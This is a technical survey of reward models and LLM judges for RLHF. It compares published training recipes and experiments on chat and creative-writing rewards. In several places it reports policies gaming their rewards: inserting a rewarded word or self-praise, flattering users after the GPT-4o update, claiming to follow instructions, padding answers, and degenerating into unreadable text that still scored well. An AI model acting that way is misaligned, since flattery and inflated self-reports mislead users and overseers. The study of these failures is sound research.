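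Unfamiliar prompts could make training unstable or even cause it to collapse, so the team used only prompts from the reward model's own training data. Unfamiliar prompts may also help explain why Amazon had trouble with HelpSteer3. NVIDIA's reward model had been trained on that dataset and was nine times as large as Amazon's, although the policies also differed. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts in the RLHF data lowered the score on a competition benchmark by 2%, so the team removed them and used programs to check mathematics answers instead.

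The policies improved on nearly every benchmark after RLHF but got worse at following precise instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this partly to a conflict between what people like and what a strict checker requires, and suggests that a large generative reward model might handle both. NVIDIA offers the scalar model for download as *Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B* and its training data on the *Nemotron-Cascade* project website.

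By then NVIDIA had built a generative reward model for another assistant, Nemotron 3 Nano, because it expected such models to generalise better and be harder to exploit. It trained the reasoning model Qwen3-235B to write a comparison of two responses, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rank the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching human scores and rankings. The training data also included a synthetic set of safety examples.

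To save compute, NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with its neighbours. This takes 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed for every pair. If both responses in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, which favours the first response, the first gains 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 points and the second loses 1.5, giving final scores of 5.5 and 2.5. Each response's base reward is the average of the scores from its two comparisons, which NVIDIA then adjusts to discourage unnecessary length.

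For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA returned to comparing all 120 pairs because it wanted a better training signal. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a different refinement, a judge that follows written principles. NVIDIA used these principles to guide the policy's behaviour on safety and on questions about its own identity. It applied the judge throughout a long stage of mixed reinforcement learning and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. The judge still learned from human preference data, so the written principles supplemented the preferences it had learned.

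In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a teacher model for chat by comparing every response with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, a public Google model, instead of with the policy's other responses. It also replaced its earlier single overall score with an average of separate scores for the criteria in a rubric. With a fixed answer, a response no longer benefits when the policy's other responses are weak, but the quality and style of Gemma's answer can now affect the reward. NVIDIA also penalised the length of the new judge's reasoning during the judge's training. Combined with a quicker way of generating text, this made policy training substantially faster.

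Generative reward models can be public checkpoints too. NVIDIA released the judge for Nemotron 3 Super under a permissive licence in March 2026 as *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026). If many developers adopted it, a flaw in its weights could spread as a flaw in a scalar model could, although developers would be able to inspect its written assessments.

### Apertus and Olmo 3

Some recipes use both kinds of reward. The developers of the first Apertus, a Swiss public-sector model from 2025, used Qwen3-32B to classify 380,537 prompts as uncontroversial and 72,698 as having answers that depend on moral or political commitments. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored responses to the first group. The developers added prompts from other datasets to the second group and used Qwen3-32B as a judge to score how well each response followed a charter based on Swiss constitutional values.

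The sorting was rough. In a test, the classifier matched 73% of 800 human labels, and two human labellers agreed with each other only 66% of the time. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97% of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow the charter's principles, including one on preventing harm. The survey doesn't show whether respondents would agree with the judge about a particular response.

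The Swiss judge worked rather like a scalar reward model. The developers instructed it to give a number from 1 to 9 without thinking or explaining. They then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If it gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the score was 7.4. Unlike the Skywork model, the judge had written principles to apply, which the developers could change without collecting new preferences.

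The developers used ranks to avoid relying on an arbitrary zero. Their training algorithm compared each response with ten that the model wrote before preference training, and gave it a value equal to the share of those ten that scored no higher. A response that matched or beat seven of the ten got 0.7, whether the original scores were near −4 or near 17. This takes less compute than having the policy write new responses throughout training, because the developers can generate and score everything in advance.

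*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes using LLM judges to check some of the successor model's supervised fine-tuning data. The developers found both needless refusals and harmful answers in a public safety dataset, so they generated new answers with a safety-tuned model and had a Qwen3-235B judge verify them. The judge affects safety through the examples the model imitates, before reinforcement learning starts.

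The Allen Institute for AI used no separate reward model in its Olmo 3 recipe of November 2025. For DPO, it took the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would usually be better. This method doesn't require comparing the two answers, but training on the pairs can also have side effects. Qwen3-32B also judged open-ended chat in the later reinforcement learning stage of the reasoning model, so Olmo 3 depends on the same Qwen model in both stages.

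### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Closed laboratories rarely publish this much detail, but OpenAI explained part of its process in early May 2025, after an update went wrong. In late April, it had released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI said it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Automatic evaluations and tests with a small group of users had also looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's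 behaviour was slightly off.

The episode shows that user feedback directly affected the training of a widely used assistant. It doesn't show whether OpenAI trained a scalar reward model on the clicks, or what kind of model produced the main signal. Ordinary users were rewarding answers that pleased them, not attacking the model. But anyone with an account can click the same buttons, so people the developer hasn't chosen can influence a reward based on those clicks.

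### The recipes compared

In the table, a dash means the developer's description doesn't identify a specific reward for that use. "Same" means the same reward as for chat.

| Model | Date | Reward for chat | Reward for safety | Reward for writing | Who made the reward model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Several signals, including user feedback | A signal of unstated type | – | OpenAI | No |
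| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Policy judges itself with written criteria | Same | Same | Moonshot AI | Final model only |
| Apertus | 2025 | Scalar model; LLM judge for controversial topics | Same | – | Skywork; Alibaba (judge) | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Pairs from a large and a small model, then an LLM judge | – | – | Alibaba | Yes |
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | Scalar model | Same | – | NVIDIA, from a Qwen model | Yes |
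| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2026 | Generative reward model | Same, with synthetic safety data | Same | NVIDIA, from a Qwen model | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | Generative reward model | Same, with written principles | – | NVIDIA, from a Qwen model | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Policy judges itself, guided by rubrics | – | – | DeepSeek | Final model only |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Scalar model | Same | Same | Skywork, from a Qwen model | Yes |
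| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | – | Judge checks training examples | – | Alibaba (safety judge) | Yes (safety judge) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Generative reward model with rubric scores | – | – | NVIDIA | – |

Five of the recipes from 2026 identify a reward for chat, and only Amazon's uses a scalar reward model. But three of the five come from NVIDIA and share much of their method, so a fairer count is one developer in three. Developers rarely give writing its own reward and mostly use their chat reward for it. Qwen models are common as judges and as the starting point for both scalar and generative reward models.

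These counts probably don't represent the industry. Most of the developers in the table release their models' weights, and teams that publish recipes have a reason to use public components. Amazon's team, for example, chose the Skywork model partly for reproducibility. It doesn't report a run with a judge instead, so the recipe shows that a small public reward model can improve a large assistant, but not that it was the best option. A company that keeps its methods secret might use a private scalar model trained on years of user data. The table would omit that model, making scalar models look rarer than they are.

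Chang and colleagues complain that post-training reports often omit details another team would need, and they note that some of their own conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests. Developers also tend to change several things at once. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, RLHF with a generative reward model took a Nemotron-Cascade 2 policy from 40.6% to 71.2% in 160 steps, while Amazon's Skywork scalar model took Rufus-Air from 38.6% to 53.0%. Much of the difference in gains could come from the generative model's size, about 30 times that of the scalar model, or from the projects' different policies or prompts.

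## Experiments on chat: scalar reward models against judges and rubrics

An experiment can change the reward and hold everything else constant, unlike a comparison of published recipes. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton did this in September 2025, in a study mainly about whether a chat model improves if it learns to write out a plan before answering. Planning helped, but the choice of reward model mattered far more.

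### Three reward models, one training setup

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In most runs, the team first fine-tuned the policy on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach it the format. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts to ChatGPT. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, so the reward model scored roughly 60,000 responses per run. It read the final answer but not the plan. The team measured chat quality by averaging results on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, three benchmarks in which an LLM judge compares the policy's answers with another model's.

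Most runs used a first-generation Skywork scalar model. The team then retrained the Llama policy with Skywork-Reward-V2 and with ArmoRM, an older public model that combines scores for several qualities into one. All three reward models are Llama models with 8 billion parameters. These are the results for the policy that plans first:

| Reward model | Chat average | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) |
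|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 11.5 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | 14.8 | 54.6 |
| Skywork, first generation | 35.4 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

ArmoRM raised the chat average by 3.3 points and Skywork-Reward-V2 raised it by 27.5. Several other choices affected the same policy less than the choice of reward model did. With the first Skywork model, replacing GRPO with a version of DPO that samples fresh responses lowered the score by 13.7 points, training on a random mix of prompts lowered it by 9.9, and leaving out the planning lowered it by 3.3. Without the initial fine-tuning, however, the algorithm could matter more than the reward model. A Llama policy that skipped this fine-tuning and planned before responding averaged 15.6 with GRPO and −21.1 with DPO (WildBench scores can be negative).

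The gaps between the reward models are large enough to push teams towards the same checkpoint. Comparing several reward models means repeating the training run for each one, whereas copying the best published choice takes almost no work. Bhaskar and colleagues picked Skywork for its benchmark scores and its record in other people's experiments, and their result gives other teams another reason to pick it. However, the experiment that swapped reward models covers one policy and three reward models, and the best reward model for chat also did the most damage to general knowledge.

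The policy can learn a reward model's quirks quickly. In a separate test, the team added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the Skywork scores, to the reward of any response that contained the word "absolutely". The share of responses containing the word rose from at most 3% at the start to at least 95% after 100 training steps. The increase was faster for the policy that planned first, which used the word in 96% of responses by step 70, compared with 19% for the policy that answered directly. Milder habits also appeared under the ordinary reward. The share of responses containing self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 percentage points for the planning policy and 11 for the other.

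The Princeton team also compared their policies with models that other groups had trained using different rewards. One group rewarded word overlap with a reference answer. On the three chat benchmarks and a creative writing test, its Llama model averaged 11.6, against 24.0 for the Princeton policy built from the same pretrained model. Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists in their paper *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Their Qwen model averaged 32.1, against 48.3 for the Princeton one.

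These models were downloaded already trained, so they differed in more than their rewards. The Princeton policies also planned before answering, and the Qwen policy had been fine-tuned on Gemini's responses. After this fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the Qwen policy already averaged 33.6, slightly more than the checklist model. Reinforcement learning with Skywork then raised its average to 48.3, but nobody knows what a checklist would have achieved from the same starting point.

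### What a benchmark score predicts

A team that can't try every reward model will probably look at a leaderboard. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* partly to test whether that works. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

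The scores predicted performance well in best-of-n sampling but much less well in reinforcement learning. As in NVIDIA's experiments, reward models with poor scores tended to produce worse policies, but among decent reward models a higher score didn't reliably produce a better policy. Policies also did much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from their own. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model itself.

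If developers followed that advice, reuse would be less concentrated. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. The Skywork model that Bhaskar and colleagues used is a Llama model, and it raised the chat average of their Qwen policy from 18.8 to 34.7. The matching Llama policy gained more, from 11.5 to 35.4, but Bhaskar and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen's developers had already tuned it more heavily for such benchmarks. Amazon's recipe also mixed families, using a Qwen reward model with a GLM policy.

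Skywork-Reward-V2's eight models include both Llama and Qwen versions, which makes the advice easier to follow but doesn't reduce the dependence on one supplier. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs. People checked a small part of them, with help from search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and the team concentrated new labelling on the kinds of pairs its current reward model got wrong. In a second, automatic stage, trained reward models helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep or correct. This left 26 million pairs for training, most of which no person had checked. A developer who switches from the Llama version to the Qwen version gets a different network trained on the same data, including any flaws in it.

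The first Skywork generation used only about 80,000 pairs. In the Princeton experiment, a dataset more than 300 times as large raised the chat average by 3.6 points. That is roughly the kind of diminishing return Aouad and colleagues would predict, although the quality of the data changed too.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The model gets 92.8% on RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Within RewardBench 2, it scores 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.2% on precise instructions, such as a limit on length. Amazon's team saw the same weakness in the Qwen version and removed such prompts from its final stage.

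### The same preferences in two kinds of reward model

Public reward models differ in their data as well as their design, so comparing scalar and generative models is fairer when both are trained on the same preferences. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RRC* with the 40,500 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. From the same Llama model, they trained a scalar reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and a generative one that explains its verdict, each at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the fine-tuning examples and training prompts were the same as in the Princeton study.

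The generative models were clearly better at picking the preferred response in a pair, but this did little to improve the trained policies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the verdict is converted into a reward. A generative model picks the better of two responses, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each. The usual method compares each response with a reference response from the policy and uses the probability of the verdict "A" as the reward. Once the model has written out its reasoning, however, the probability of its verdict is close to 1. A response slightly better than the reference and one far better can both get about 0.99, which leaves GRPO almost no difference in reward to learn from.

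Their alternative counts wins instead of using the probabilities. The policy writes eight responses, the judge compares them in pairs, and each win earns 0.1, so a response that beats five of the other seven gets 0.5. Sometimes the verdicts form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To resolve loops, the method asks the judge about each pair eight times and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. A second version compares each response with eight fixed ones written by a frozen model, so that the standard doesn't rise as the policy improves.

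With 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering, the results were:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Generative, wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Generative, wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 58.1 |
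| The same with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 |

With the usual method of converting verdicts into rewards, the generative model beat the scalar one on AlpacaEval 2 but lost on WildBench. It beat the scalar model on both when the rewards came from counting wins. The conversion method therefore mattered at least as much as having a judge, which may explain why earlier attempts to replace scalar models were disappointing.

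The comparison still isn't perfectly even. HelpSteer3 includes the annotators' written reasons, and only the generative models learned from them. The table also has no scalar model with its scores converted to ranks, the method the Apertus developers used, so part of the gain may come from ranking rather than from the judge. The scalar model here was also newly trained on modest data. In the Princeton study, the first-generation Skywork model took the same Llama policy from 34.5 to 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a gain of 24 points, compared with 14 for the best method in *RRC*. The two studies used different graders, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But a developer's real alternative to a judge is a strong public checkpoint, and beating a home-made scalar model doesn't show that a judge would beat that checkpoint.

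### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Written reasoning is supposed to be the main advantage of a generative reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on creative writing by training some judges to reason first and others to output only "A" or "B". Every model came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to show which story was preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This "gold" judge stood in for human readers, much as the large reward model did for Gao and colleagues. The researchers used its labels on further stories to train smaller judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They then used DPO to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' choices between fresh pairs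 of the policies' stories. Finally, the gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style Elo ratings.

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating. The average gap was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters improved from 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

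Increasing the judge's size also helped, even beyond the size of the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719. Stories could be repetitive even when ratings were at their highest. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak shared the same opening line.

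The result depends heavily on the gold judge, which is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may have similar biases to the judges it favoured. Raychev and colleagues checked this with a larger Qwen judge on 80 pairs of stories from two settings. The gold ratings imply that the answer-only side should have won about 68% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. It won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 42 of 80 overall, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible for the result. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model, but it weakens the assumption that a judge with better benchmark accuracy, or with written reasons, must be a better source of rewards.

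One possible explanation is that judges' reasons are often poor. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) broke human explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points and counted how many a judge also raised. In one example, a user wanted advertisements with a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people had preferred. The stronger model, o3, noticed that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. But o3-mini praised the winner for announcing that its advertisements were "Under 100 Characters" and for using emoji, and matched none of the four human points.

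Judges like that could easily reward a policy for claiming to follow instructions. The team therefore trained a judge whose reward was the product of two scores, one for the right verdict and one for matching the human reasons, so a correct guess with bad reasons received little reward. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised accuracy by 3% on RM-Bench and 7% on JudgeBench, another test of judges. Using the judge to train a policy improved creative writing on Arena-Hard v2 by 7%. The method needs human explanations as well as human choices, so it reduces dependence on shortcuts but not on preference data.

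### From criteria to a reward

Rubrics give the judge the reasons in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and compute

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. For Maria's letter, mentioning her father's death might be essential, offering specific help important and keeping to the 150-word limit optional, while the pitfall might be assuming something about her religion. Letter B mentions the death and is short enough but fails the other two criteria. Its reward is (1.0 + 0.3) / (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 1.3 / 2.9, or about 0.45. Equal weights would give it 0.5.

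Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Adding a rubric that a language model had written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. Using rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%.

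Much of a rubric's value therefore comes from the expert knowledge behind it. One of the medical rubrics, for a patient with dangerously acidic blood, requires the response to calculate a full dose of 780 units of bicarbonate but recommend giving about 150 in the first four hours. A judge without that criterion would need that medical knowledge already. The exact weights seem less important, since removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate set of runs.

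This study compared its rubric rewards only with ratings by a judge, so it shows that criteria improve a judge but not that they beat a scalar reward model. It also covers medicine and science, where a good answer has more checkable content than a typical chat response. The test resembles the training, since both use rubrics. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, where the looser rubric method beat plain ratings by a relative 7% or so.

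### Keeping an overall score

A response can meet every criterion and still be worse than another, because criteria marked one at a time miss how the parts fit together. Weng and colleagues, of Fudan University and China Telecom, therefore add two other scores to the rubric. The judge also rates the response as a whole from 0 to 10, and small programs check requirements such as length or forbidden words. GPT-5 writes the rubrics and a Qwen model writes the programs, both before training begins, so every response to a prompt faces the same standard. The reward is

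R = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α),

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If letter B gets 0.45 on the rubric and 6 out of 10 overall and passes the word count, then with α = 1 its reward is (0.45 + 1 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.68. During training, Weng and colleagues gradually lower α, on the theory that the overall impression is most useful early on.

Their experiment includes the direct comparison that the others lack. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model several times with different rewards but the same prompts, settings and compute. One of the rewards was an unmodified Skywork-Reward-V2. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows precise instructions, and WritingBench covers many kinds of writing.

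| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The full hybrid scored highest in every column, but it beat Skywork by 13.1 points on IFEval and only 0.6 on WritingBench, and repeated tests vary by about 0.6 points. On writing, the scalar model did slightly better than the rubric alone and much better than a judge that gave only an overall score, which reached 53.2. So the judge needed criteria to roughly match a small downloaded model on writing, and it clearly beat that model only on following instructions, many of which a program can check.

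The Princeton results fit this pattern. GRPO with the first Skywork reward model reduced the planning Llama policy's IFEval score from 56.0 to 36.4. Bhaskar and colleagues blamed the reward model, since a model of general preferences is poor at detecting whether a response has obeyed a rule such as "do not use commas". A developer could fix much of this by adding program checks to a scalar reward model, but Weng and colleagues did not include that combination in their comparison.

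They also used the full hybrid to train stronger policies. On Arena-Hard v2, it raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 28.3 to 47.8 and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 30.6 to 38.5. No matching runs used a scalar reward model. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid scores 85.1%, one point more than Skywork-Reward-V2, so the benchmark barely reflects the large difference on instructions.

### Ranking by criteria

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics with counting wins. The judge compares every pair of responses separately on each criterion. The results form a table with a row for each response and a column for each criterion, and each cell holds the share of the other responses that the response beat on that criterion.

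A criterion gets more weight if it separates the current responses and doesn't repeat another criterion. If all eight letters to Maria are under 150 words, the word limit gets no weight. The method then builds two imaginary responses, one with the best result on every criterion and one with the worst. If D⁺ is a response's distance from the best and D⁻ its distance from the worst, the reward is D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻). A plain average lets a very good result on one criterion cancel a very bad one on another, and this formula is meant to preserve such differences.

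Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged its scores on four chat and writing benchmarks. Ordinary rubric scoring with GRPO reached 54.8, and the best method that scores responses one at a time reached 56.1. Comparing responses with one another and counting overall wins, as in *RRC*, reached 61.8, and comparing them separately on each criterion reached 63.0. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing responses at all. Comparing by criterion also multiplies the number of judgments by the number of criteria. Having the judge decide on all criteria at once avoids this but lowers the average to 62.2.

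*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to rank responses with less compute. For each prompt, it stores a few earlier responses in order of quality as reference points. The judge places each new response between two reference points and compares new responses directly only if they fall between the same two. New responses can become reference points as the policy improves. In tests that also used Qwen3-8B, this method beat the best one-at-a-time method by 3.8 points on average and nearly matched counting wins with less than half as many judge tokens.

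### Who grades the results

The highest scores in these studies need the most caution. *MatrixReward* and *RankBuffer* each used a single Qwen model, different in each paper, both to supply rewards during training and to grade the benchmarks afterwards. A policy trained to please a judge will score well with that judge, whether or not people would agree. Counting wins took a Llama policy to 38.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in *RRC*, which used GPT-5 as the grader. The same method took Qwen3-8B to 83.6 in *MatrixReward*. The policies also differ, so the shared judge may not explain the whole gap, but 83.6 does not measure how often people would prefer the answers.

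Some of this bias cancels out when every method in a comparison trains on the same judge, but not when one policy learned from a judge and the other from a scalar reward model, because a grader that resembles the judge will tend to favour the first policy. The near tie on WritingBench is therefore more impressive for Skywork, since Weng and colleagues' rubric judge and the WritingBench grader were both language models. The IFEval gap is more reliable evidence against the scalar model because programs grade IFEval.

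Human checks are rare and small. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the planning policy to the one that answered directly in 62% of cases, and to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size, in 60%. With 50 prompts, even the 62% is compatible with an even split. Both small policies were also trained with the same scalar reward model, so the comparison doesn't test a scalar reward against a judge.

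## Experiments on creative writing: learned taste, written criteria and expert texts

Fiction readers like to be surprised, which makes their taste hard to turn into a reward. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a test of story judging from votes on Reddit, where users post short stories in response to prompts. They read 50 pairs of stories and found that the more popular one often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. The less popular one was often dry or confusing, but grammatical errors seldom explained the difference.

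When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model fitted to these votes, one habit the policy developed was a late revelation that a character's guilty secret had really been a noble act. A policy rewarded for this ending will use it for prompt after prompt, until the twist no longer surprises readers and something they valued has become a mannerism.

Readers' tastes also differ, although not completely. Fein and colleagues cite older research in which expert writers largely agreed in ranking poems and prose. Their own data come from votes on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so a reward model fitted to the votes learns that group's consensus.

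### How often models agree with readers

Votes are a noisy measure of quality, because older stories have had more time to collect them and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues used only stories with at least ten votes, and kept a pair only if the two stories had a clear gap in votes and the more popular one appeared later. They also dropped pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training. Without the length balancing, a small reward model did not get past 70% agreement and strongly favoured the longer story.

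| Model | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B as a judge | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 73% |
| Generative reward model that reasons first | 72% |
| Generative reward model that only answers | 78% |
| Scalar reward model | 78% |

The last three models were trained on the votes, and the best of them had at most 8 billion parameters. Reasoning lowered accuracy here, whereas in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues it raised accuracy but produced worse policies. The general judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

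Agreement was much lower on new stories written by AI. The team had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the model's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41% of the time. That is a weak result when comparing the best and worst of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

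Models that do well on general benchmarks can also judge writing poorly. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tested several on two sets of Chinese preferences, one for essays and literary work and the other for everyday messages and posts. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that scores 94.3% on RewardBench picked the preferred text about 56% of the time in both sets. The team's own scalar model, trained on 200,000 in-house pairs, reached 64.7% and 62.8%. Developers who care about Chinese writing therefore have a good reason to train a private reward model instead of downloading a popular one.

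A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the texts. In the same project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. For this reason, *EnGRICH* (2026), a study of judges that learn from human critiques, presents every LitBench pair in both orders. It also adds 1,959 pairs from a separate test of writing quality.

### Comparing texts with one another

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba also trained a judge that compares two texts. It writes criteria suited to the pair, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text. For training data, the team rescored 30,000 in-house pairs of texts with a scalar reward model and kept about 10,000 in which the preferred text scored well and clearly higher than the other.

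Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample judgments for 1,000 of these pairs in both orders. The 500 pairs it judged correctly in both orders became starting examples for the new judge, a Qwen3-32B model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for scoring the preferred text higher. A gap of less than 2 points earned only part of the reward, so scores of 7.5 and 6.5 earned half.

During training, the policy writes 16 texts for each prompt, and the method picks one at random as the reference. A text that beats the reference gets +1 and any other gets −1, and these values serve directly as advantages. An unusually good or bad reference would give almost every text the same value, so the method drops the prompt if 13 or more of the 16 values are the same. Because the reference comes from the current policy, it gets better as the policy improves.

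The team compared this with GRPO on its scalar reward model, starting from two different policies:

| Starting policy | Reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen3-32B | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pretrained Qwen3-32B | Scalar model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pretrained Qwen3-32B | Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned writing model | Scalar model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
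| Fine-tuned writing model | Pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy with the highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, had degenerated into writing largely unreadable text. This is a serious problem for WritingBench, the benchmark on which Weng and colleagues found scalar and rubric rewards nearly tied. The in-house test detected the failure, and its grader is itself a scalar reward model, fitted to human preferences on the test's own 211 prompts.

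The scalar-trained policy also padded its responses with explanations of how well the text met the request. These made up about 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise judge. Yet the scalar model was more accurate than the pairwise judge on held-out preferences, by 64.7% to 57.5% on the literary set. The two runs differed in algorithm as well as reward, and some of the pairwise policy's advantage may come from counting wins against a reference, as it did in the chat experiments.

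### A learned taste with a separate check on instructions

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a scalar reward model with a separate check on instructions, the combination missing from Weng and colleagues' comparison. The scalar model, built at the Chinese company Tencent, learned from 200,000 human comparisons of writing. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, turned each prompt's requirements into a checklist, and a text passed only if it met every item.

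Averaging the two results can still reward an excellent text that breaks the rules. The team instead subtracts a penalty from every text that fails the checklist, and makes the penalty just large enough to push all of them below the group's average:

penalty = (n × (b + m) − S) / (n − k).

Here n is the number of texts, b is the best score among those that break a rule, m is a safety margin, S is the sum of the scores and k is the number of texts that break a rule. Suppose three letters to Maria score 8, 7 and 3, and the first breaks a rule by exceeding 150 words. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 18) / 2 = 4.5. The scores become 3.5, 7 and 3, with a mean of 4.5, so only the letter that scored 7 gets a positive advantage.

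The main policy was Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 8,739 writing prompts. Claude 4 Opus compared the policy's texts with reference answers that human experts had chosen from the outputs of six strong models.

| Reward | Wins against reference answers | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Scalar model only | 8.0% | 80.4% |
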